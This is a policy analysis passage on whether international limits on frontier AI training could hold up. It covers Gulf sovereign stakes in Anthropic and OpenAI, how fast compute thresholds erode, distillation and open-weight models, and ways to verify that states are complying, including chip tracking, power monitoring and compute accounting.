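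Investors can also have influence without votes, and the terms of the private rounds are mostly secret. An investor may have negotiated the right to see accounts or other information. MGX's board reviewed Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue growth in October, before either company was public. That is normal for an investor and doesn't imply access to research. But the board's chairman is a national security adviser whose other company is building a data centre for OpenAI, so he might learn things from combining these roles that a pension fund wouldn't. GIC says its partnership with Anthropic goes beyond financial backing (Chong, 2026, *‘IPO and beyond’*). This may mean only that GIC's own staff and companies use Claude.

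Contracts can give more leverage than shares. According to Zinner, Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers determine when it can draw on their financing, which deliveries release a payment and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic, but a government seeking influence would probably do better as a landlord or lender than as a small shareholder. Abu Dhabi will be OpenAI's landlord once Stargate UAE opens and could threaten to interrupt service there, though most of OpenAI's computing is elsewhere.

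A state can also influence a company through money it hasn't yet invested. A developer that expects to need another $10 billion next year has a reason not to annoy a state that might provide it. This influence doesn't appear in a prospectus. It should be weaker at Anthropic now that anyone can buy the shares, but it would grow again if the company ran short of cash.

### Chips, models and a domestic industry

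The UAE has received American chips and invested in American AI, but its shareholdings don't seem to be why it got the chips. AI developers can't grant export licences. Washington granted them, partly in return for Abu Dhabi's promise to invest in American data centres. The money helped because Washington wanted the investment. Soliman, whom Hancock quotes, calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for an American industry that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars. A stake in Anthropic may have made Abu Dhabi look like a better partner, but its promises to build in the United States were more directly connected to the licences.

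There is also no sign that a state-backed investor has bought access to a model's weights. A government can pay to use the finished models like any other customer. If it wants a guarantee that its access would continue in a crisis, a developer could promise that in a contract, with or without selling shares. Corporate investors already make such separate agreements. Amazon's investment in OpenAI came with a partnership agreement, and Nvidia's with an arrangement to supply computing. In the French project, priority goes to the developer, Mistral, which gets first use of the data centres that MGX helps to pay for.

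The Gulf governments want domestic AI industries. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia aims for AI to supply 12% of economic output by 2030, and the Emirati target is 40% by 2031. Owning foreign shares helps build these industries only indirectly, through profits and business contacts. The location of whatever the money builds matters more for a limit on frontier AI. American police, not Emirati ones, can reach the chips that MGX finances at an Aligned site in the United States, and those chips would be useless for a forbidden project in Abu Dhabi. A treaty that discouraged Gulf funds from investing abroad could therefore make the limit harder to enforce if they spent the money on data centres at home.

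Money would be the smallest obstacle for a state that had decided to defect. On the earlier estimates, the computing for a project the size of Grok 4's would cost between $3 billion and $7 billion. MGX's first fund could pay for the computing for at least seven such projects, if the investors agreed and someone would sell the chips.

### Why Anthropic took the money

Anthropic used to turn some of these investors away. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its large block of Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. However, a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million worth. Semafor describes Anthropic's original objection to Gulf money as both moral and based on national security.

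Amodei explained the change in a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained. He thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He admitted that the investments would enrich authoritarian rulers and said he wasn't thrilled about this, but thought it hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from it. He distinguished narrowly financial investment from building large training clusters in the region, which he thought would give authoritarian governments a part of the AI supply chain that they could use for military purposes.

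The memo also contains much of the critics' case. Amodei foresaw that the prospect of future investment would give these governments some soft power, and that it might be hard to raise the largest sums without making other concessions. He proposed raising as much as Anthropic could without conceding anything, and refusing if the investors asked for more. Critics doubt that a company can hold to this once it has built its spending plans around the money. They also point out that Anthropic has long warned against letting autocracies gain from advanced AI, and that all of MGX's profit goes to investors led by an autocracy.

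Amodei replied that Anthropic had tried and failed to stop the industry from depending on the Gulf, and as a single company was then stuck with the consequences. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with investors in place of training runs. Accepting the money lets Anthropic keep up with OpenAI and xAI if they take it too, and get ahead of them if they don't. OpenAI has been more comfortable with its Gulf partnerships and presents them as a way to get other countries to build on American AI rather than Chinese systems.

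The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. Anthropic has since raised far more than $100 billion from investors outside the Gulf. But it had to stay near the frontier to attract them, and MGX's money may have helped it do so. MGX also invested in the February round, three months before Anthropic's valuation more than doubled.

### Could governments restrict the money?

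The United States already screens foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. The committee can review a foreign purchase that gives control of an American business, impose conditions on it or ask the president to block it. Since 2018 it can also review some smaller stakes in companies that have critical technology or sensitive personal data, which frontier developers probably do. A small stake generally falls under this power only if the investor gets one of the following:

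- a board seat or the right to observe board meetings
- access to technical information that isn't public
- a say in decisions about the technology or data

CFIUS is designed to catch influence and leaks, so a purely financial investment usually escapes review. A fund controlled by a foreign government must notify the committee before it acquires 25% or more of the votes in a company like Anthropic, and MGX's stake there is far below that. Congress could lower the threshold for frontier developers or forbid state shareholders altogether. But in 2025 the Trump administration ordered a faster procedure for investors from friendly countries that keep their distance from America's adversaries.

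Rules on outward investment restrict what a country's own investors can fund abroad. Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and required them to report investments in developers of models above 10²³. Congress put a version of the programme into law that December. An AI agreement could extend the same rule to any country that refuses to join, without new definitions, because the rule already uses a compute threshold. But the rule stops only American money, and it exempts publicly traded shares. Z.ai and MiniMax each raised more than half a billion dollars by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. A rich country outside the agreement would lose even less, since it can fund the project itself.

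Disclosure would at least show who owns what. American law requires a shareholder to identify itself when it acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, but MGX and GIC own too little of Anthropic for this rule to apply. Large investment managers must also publish their holdings of American-listed shares every quarter. Several sovereign funds already do, so the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic should reveal some previously secret stakes. Neither requirement would reveal a side agreement about information or access. A treaty could ask developers to publish any rights they had given to a foreign state, which would be a small burden if the investments were as passive as claimed.

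All these measures are weaker because money is interchangeable. If a treaty forbade MGX to buy new shares in Anthropic, somebody else could buy them and Anthropic would have just as much to spend. MGX could also put the same money into a private fund that bought the shares, as Gulf investors once did through SoftBank, or lend it to a company that built data centres for Anthropic. A state shut out of the chip market has no comparable alternatives.

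Anthropic also lost some control over who buys its shares when it went public. In 2024 it could tell the sellers of FTX's stake which buyers it would accept. Now anyone with a brokerage account can buy its ordinary shares, including an intermediary acting for a government.

Amazon, Google and Nvidia, all American, are much larger investors than any sovereign fund, so the US government could slow OpenAI and Anthropic by forbidding those three to invest. But OpenAI and Anthropic are American too, so a government willing to do that could limit their training runs directly.

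### What ownership does to a state's incentives

Washington can also seize or freeze shares in American companies. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. They could do the same to a holdout's AI investments, which would raise *L*, the loss a state expects if others catch it breaking an agreement.

In the earlier example, a state had a 30% chance of building a system worth $100 billion. With an 80% chance of detection and a $20 billion penalty, it expected to gain $30 billion and lose $16 billion, so it defected. Suppose it also owned $25 billion of American AI shares and was sure of losing them if others detected its project. Its expected loss would rise to 0.8 × 45, or $36 billion, and it would comply. Perfect detection without the shares would have raised the expected loss to only $20 billion, so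 the state would still have defected. If the system were worth $1 trillion, the expected gain would be $300 billion, and the state would defect even with the shares at risk.

The state could sell its shares before they were frozen. That was difficult when the shares were private, but the listing will make it easier once any restrictions on early sales expire. A sudden sale would arouse suspicion, though the state could sell gradually and call it prudent. Data centres are harder to sell quickly, so MGX's share of Aligned may be a better guarantee of its good behaviour than its share of Anthropic. Freezing assets could also harm the country that does it, because other governments would notice and some would move their money elsewhere. A freeze on stakes in the American developers would hardly affect China's state funds, which have little or nothing invested in them.

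Ownership also gives a state a motive to oppose limits. If an agreement cut Anthropic's value by 40%, the owner of $25 billion of its shares would lose $10 billion even if nobody broke the agreement. MGX's gain already shrank by at least $1.7 billion when Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91 on their second day. A government in this position might lobby Washington against a limit, alongside the companies and their other shareholders, or ask for compensation before signing.

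The effect on share prices would depend on the limit. A cap near today's frontier would let companies keep selling their current products, reduce the cost of developing new ones, and protect the leaders from competition. Profits might rise for a while, but investors have paid for growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A limit that stopped every company from doing this would remove the threat from rivals, but also much of the expected growth. The long pause that some campaigners want would probably hurt the shares badly.

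Both motives look weak given Abu Dhabi's wealth. Its sovereign funds manage well over $1 trillion, so losing $10 billion on Anthropic would take less than 1% of their assets, and losing the whole stake would be painful but not disastrous. The Emirates depends more on the United States for chips and military protection than it does on this investment. Iran's attacks this year have made the need for that protection hard to forget.

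## How long would control over chips keep working?

Denying chips to a small state works only while a frontier model needs more chips than the state can get, and the number needed falls over time as developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing. A latecomer can copy their methods, train on their models' outputs or get hold of the finished models.

### How fast compute needs fall

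Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, although better training data probably accounts for much of that fall. To measure the fall, they usually pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and calculate how fast that minimum dropped.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the falling price of running open-weight models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, but direct comparisons between models range from twofold to 400-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic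 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets sixtyfold by weighting some ability levels more than others, which is a subjective choice. The median across levels was sixteenfold.

Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, but he admits that his guess might change from day to day. Few developers publish their training compute, so a single pair of models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a 240-million-fold improvement over a year.

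Epoch AI's capability index allows a less extreme comparison. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored slightly higher than Grok 4 had six months earlier. Training Kimi took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/86 of what Grok 4 took. A thousand H100s could do that much computation in five and a half months. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Kimi's figure leaves out experiments and any help from other companies' models. Even so, to match Grok 4's abilities, a small state no longer needs as much compute as Grok 4 took.

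### How quickly a fixed threshold decays

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP allows models that would take 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP to train today. If *r* is 3, a developer who obeys the limit could, two years from now, train a model that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To stay equally strict, the threshold must fall tenfold every log 10 ÷ log *r* years.

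| Yearly fall in compute needs | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after one year, in today's terms | After two years | Time until the threshold must fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2 years 1 month |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1 year |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 months |

In the last row, after two years, a training run within the strictest proposed limit would produce a model better than today's frontier models. A treaty body that lowered the threshold each time it became half as strict would have to do so once a year at the slowest rate, every seven or eight months at the threefold rate, and every two months at the fastest.

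Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, but each cut puts the limit within reach of smaller clusters. A thousand H100s take a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten take a month to reach 10²², and the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 outside monitored sites. Two tenfold cuts from 10²⁴ would therefore bring the limit down to what an unmonitored cluster can reach in a month. This would take a little over four years if the limit fell threefold a year, two years if it fell tenfold, and just over one if it fell sixtyfold.

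Restricting research would slow the decay. Halving its pace would reduce a tenfold yearly change to about threefold, so each threshold would last twice as long. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restriction on research. He adds that limits on compute probably can't work at all once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

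### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, can save a latecomer a good deal of compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a tentative guess that distillation cuts compute needs several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics.

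DeepSeek's experiments show that smaller models benefit less from being trained on a stronger model's outputs. Its R1 model scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the smaller open-weight models DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilling R1 in this way takes only about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

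Distillation brings a student model closer to its teacher's ability but is a poor way to surpass it. Developers still need large-scale trial-and-error training to produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. If the leading developers paused, anyone allowed to use their best public models could keep distilling from them, but no better teacher would appear. The leaders could also restrict their strongest models to selected customers.

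### Open-weight and stolen models

A holdout can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, though the estimate depends on who is measuring and what they measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April, the model looked about two months behind the leaders on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, so the longer lag may be closer to what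 a user would notice.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the lag in hacking skills narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from October.

| Measured by | What | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
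| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average of leading open models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

An open model can match a closed model's best result and still be less reliable. According to NIST (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The lag also varies over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. All these comparisons leave out unreleased closed models.

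Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If countries agreed on a limit tomorrow, every holdout would still have access to a model only a few months behind today's public frontier. Chip controls would do little to stop holdouts from using it, since Barnett notes that a few chips can run a frontier model.

Stealing the weights of a closed model would remove the lag. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry in a little over two hours. Leading developers can monitor and slow such transfers, but training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, all of which developers have to guard. Governments couldn't rely on developers to delete the weights either. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer could secretly keep a copy much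 more easily than an outsider could take one.

A state that downloads or steals a model's weights has the current model but not the means to train the next one. If members consider today's models safe enough to keep using, a holdout that has one poses no greater danger than the members do. A stolen model above the agreed ceiling would be much more dangerous, which is a reason to set the ceiling before anyone trains one.

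### Spreading a training run over many sites

Distributed training lets a developer use chips that are far apart. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections can replace some of the very fast links that a large run normally needs. Both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on how to do this efficiently.

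Distributing a training run across small clusters undermines low limits most. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for nine months perform about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Seven such clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft, could together exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. At half that efficiency, it would take fourteen. A run of Grok 4's size would need about 3,300 clusters even if distributing the work didn't reduce efficiency.

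A state that spreads its training across sites still needs at least as many chips in total, so denying it chips remains as effective, but the project is harder to find. Dispersing data centres to protect them from missiles, as the Emirates may do, would also reduce training capacity less than it does now. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Small companies and universities would bear much of the burden of a lower size limit, and a competent government might disguise the traffic.

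### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already speed up the work of making better AI. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. If AI systems took over the research as well, compute needs could fall much faster than in any row of the table above.

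Economists describe this possibility with a number called the returns to research. If doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. Above 1, better AI speeds up research enough that each further improvement comes sooner, while below 1 the process slows down. Existing estimates lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than not, but gives about a 15% chance that efficiency would rise 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow AI as capable as 10²⁹ FLOP can produce today.

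A small state could gain a lot from automating research. If it lacks two hundred experienced researchers, it could run copies of a downloaded or stolen model instead, and rules that track human researchers wouldn't catch them. It would need chips to run the copies and test their ideas, so a large company could automate far more research than a state with 10,000 chips. But the company wouldn't be using its chips for this during a pause. Some limits may also remain however much anyone spends. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results.

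### Is the chokepoint temporary?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published in April by the London institute Chatham House, argues that chips are becoming less effective as a control and that it is outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers get around the controls. Developers such as DeepSeek improve their models through better methods, without the most advanced chips. Countries also increasingly compete over how widely they use AI, and smaller models are often good enough for that. The article concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and recommends adding compute thresholds, restrictions on how people use models, and identity checks for cloud customers.

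DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against chip controls than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI's o1 took, and R1 came out four months after o1. So DeepSeek used less compute to follow a leader, but still four times what the strictest proposed limit would allow. China also has its own chipmakers and a large technology industry, so a policy that only slows China might stop a country without them, such as Qatar.

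The frontier has also kept advancing. Suppose methods improve threefold a year for everyone, and the leaders also use five times more training compute each year, in line with the recent trend. A holdout with a fixed stock of chips would improve threefold a year and the leaders fifteenfold. If it starts with a tenth of their compute, it has a fiftieth after one year and a 250th after two. Its models keep improving, but it falls further behind. Chinese developers have avoided this by getting more chips. The leaders' budgets are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

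Chips also matter after training. One copy of a model can run on a few chips, but serving a whole economy or doing the work of thousands of researchers takes a great many. A country that wants AI throughout its economy therefore needs more computing power, even if each model is small, so Chatham House's point about adoption partly weakens its own conclusion.

Finally, followers also need chips for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai use most of their research compute for experiments, even though they can study what the leaders publish. Ho doubts that copying and distillation together can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but he doesn't rule it out.

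### How far better methods depend on compute

The strongest evidence that chips will stay important comes from studies of what drove past progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied. Methods shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. But developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same ability, so a state that hired the right people might gain more than it would from a large shipment of chips.

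Some methods also work better the more compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM it replaced. The Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The results suggest that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from a few such methods, whose benefits grew as companies built bigger models.

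*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and finds that only a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If a holdout with a fixed stock of chips could improve only that fast, it would take about 26 years to close a tenfold gap. At Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, it would take one year. How long chip denial would work depends more on which rate is closer to the truth than on any other estimate here.

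The 26-year figure is almost certainly too long. The Transformer experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They didn't test improvements in data or post-training, which probably explain much of Kimi K2.5's success with modest compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason to doubt the figure. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected to keep scaling. A state with few chips would look for methods that suit small scale, and nobody knows how many exist.

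By contrast, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. In a theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability, though the model assumes no runaway automation. A holdout cut off from new chips would probably improve by well over 9% a year, but more slowly than the industry has.

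### Catching up and overtaking

Matching earlier frontier models is much easier than advancing the frontier after other developers have stopped, because a state that is catching up knows the goal is possible and can copy those who reached it. Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure this catching up. To get past the frontier, a state must find new methods itself or use more compute than anyone has used before.

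A pause makes overtaking more likely because countries that comply stop advancing. A state with 10,000 H100s, about what Switzerland has in its Alps supercomputer, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in nine or ten months. That is a tenth of the rough estimate for training the newest models. If its methods became three times as efficient each year, the state would close that gap in a little over two years, and the final training run would take another nine or ten months. If smuggling also let it double its computing power each year, it would close the gap in about 15 months. Any further progress would put it ahead of every country that had kept to the agreement.

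The state's real progress would probably be slower. It would no longer get new ideas and stronger models from the leaders, and a ban on research elsewhere would leave it less to copy. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, it would need nearly six years to close the tenfold gap. But the gains accumulate, so the chance that some holdout has passed the frontier rises with each year of the pause, especially if the holdout can automate part of the research.

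The paused states would still have far more chips and could resume training if they saw a holdout catching up. They might regain the lead within months, but they would have to notice in time, and resuming would end the pause. Denying chips would not delay a state that already has the hardware, as the UAE would if it took full control of Stargate UAE.

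## Would a forbidden project be detected?

The paused states could respond to a holdout only if they noticed its project in time. They could look for the chips, for signs of what the chips were computing, or for the people doing the work. A large stock of chips is usually the easiest to find. But a rich small state may keep its chips in a publicly known data centre, and outsiders would then have to work out whether they were serving customers or training a forbidden model.

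Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assuming that a government might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on evading the checks. Verification and enforcement should therefore make cheating vastly harder, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. Ten thousand H100s would normally reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so a hundredfold slowdown would stretch the run to about eight years. But if better training methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, the government could wait two years and then train an equally capable model in 29 days, even at the slower pace.

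| Method | What it can show | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and factory monitoring | How many chips exist and who holds them | Feasible within a year, but no worldwide registry exists |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Technically ready, but the host must agree |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | In use |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | In early use, with a US law pending |
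| Usage records | What the chips have computed | Needs years of work |
| Monitors attached to chips | Whether a computation is allowed | Proposed designs |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites, research and plans | Established for other purposes |

### Counting the chips

A chip registry would require owners to declare which chips they have and where, and to report every sale or move. Inspectors would check a random sample and could leave cameras to see whether any chips left the building. New chips would be fairly easy to add to the registry, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could track the chips from there.

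Chips sold before the agreement are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A registry that covered 98% of them would miss 300,000, enough for three projects of 100,000 each. Inspectors could compare factory and sales records with owners' declarations to learn how many chips were missing, but not where they were.

A small state's chips should be easier to count than China's. Large deliveries to the Gulf need American licences with reporting conditions, so Washington should know roughly how many chips have arrived, even if a Gulf state refused to join an agreement.

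Inspectors also have to decide how often to visit. Nuclear inspectors can base this on a country's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that nobody can reliably estimate breakout time for AI. Inspectors can calculate when a cluster could pass a compute threshold, but not what the resulting model would be able to do.

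### What electricity use gives away

An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The last column below assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100s | Power | Largest training run in nine months (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9 × 10²⁵ |
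| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 9 × 10²⁶ |

A site with 100,000 chips would use as much electricity as about 110,000 American homes, or roughly 2% of Singapore's average demand. Satellites could photograph its substation and power lines. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building and wouldn't stand out on any national grid. Yet in nine months they could perform nine times as much computation as the strictest proposed ceiling allows.

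Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres might work if the agreement only had to cover sites with more than 50,000 chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts. For smaller sites, they would rather track the chips. Newer chips, such as those planned for Stargate UAE, need less power for the same amount of computing.

Gulf states could hide a forbidden project more easily than their size suggests. An aluminium smelter can use several times as much power as a frontier training run, and a government could build a data centre next to a smelter and supply both from the same power station. Outsiders might still notice the construction or see the waste heat in infrared images. A state could also divide the chips among a hundred small sites and train across them. Each site would draw only 1.4 megawatts, but the state would need more staff, deliveries and network traffic, any of which could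 reveal the project.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its own location by answering a signal from a server whose position is known. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer took:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Delays can only make it look farther away. A chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, therefore couldn't answer a server in Singapore in time. However, a smuggler who extracted the chip's key could put it in a machine in Singapore that would answer instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable governments.

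CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, describes these checks, combined with inspections to follow up suspicious results, as the best available option. The researchers expect the checks to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible cost. But they also find significant shortcomings, which they think policymakers have given too little attention.

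Nvidia already offers software, called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if all of those were GB300s, they would amount to less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

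The proposed Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the US Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose inspections instead of location signals. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice so that owners can't hide chips beforehand.

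In the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Chip-tracking requirements are now in the annual defence bill, whose text came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill within the week.

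These measures are meant to stop smuggling, so they would do little to stop a state from misusing chips it was allowed to have. A chip licensed for Abu Dhabi would pass every location check even if it were used to train a forbidden model there.

### What are the chips computing?

Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a finished computation leaves no physical trace on a chip, so AI inspectors would need records. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre logs every job, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

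Inspectors can check the log by repeating a random sample of the jobs and comparing the results. Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE, with the computing power of 253,000 H100s, performed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and disguised it with false entries. The run would take 69 million chip-hours, or about 3% of the site's annual capacity. If inspectors repeated 100 randomly chosen chip-hours from that year, and repeating a false entry always exposed it, they would have about a 95% chance of catching the run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up only 0.03% of the capacity, and the same 100 checks would have a 3% chance of catching it. Inspectors would need about 10,000 checks to reach 95% again, so a low ceiling on the size of runs is much harder to verify than a high one in a large data centre.

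Companies and armies won't want foreign inspectors to repeat their secret work, so the checks would have to run in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything, which would be difficult to build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues combined such a facility with simple monitoring hardware in every data centre. They concluded that states couldn't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread training across small sites with little loss, and that treaties would have to cover secret government uses of AI.

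Another method restricts the connections between chips, so inspectors wouldn't need to see code. A data centre could put its chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Serving a chatbot sends mostly text in and out of a group, but training across groups requires exchanging updates to the whole model. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours at a megabyte per second. Developers can compress these updates and exchange them less often, so the limit would slow a large training run more than prevent it. This method suits a small state that says it only wants to run finished models.

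Ammann helped propose a stronger version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A secure processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's computations locally and block any that the agreement forbade. Tampering would disable the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version of flexHEG would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

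A buyer might reasonably fear that the seller could use such a device to spy on it or shut down its economy. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose publishing the design and requiring several governments to approve any change to the rules. That might reassure Singapore, but it would be harder to persuade China to accept American hardware on these terms.

All these methods depend on access to the data centre or its hardware. Harack and colleagues conclude that one state can't reliably learn in detail what another is computing without the other's cooperation. If a holdout refuses inspectors, outsiders may know the size of its data centre fairly well but have little idea what the data centre is used for.

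### When foreign companies run the machines

A host state would find it harder to conduct a secret training run in a data center operated by a foreign company. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, so they will have records of how the chips are used and staff who would notice an attempt to take over the site. The US government would probably learn of a takeover the same day, but once the American employees were gone, it would lose most of its information about what was happening inside.

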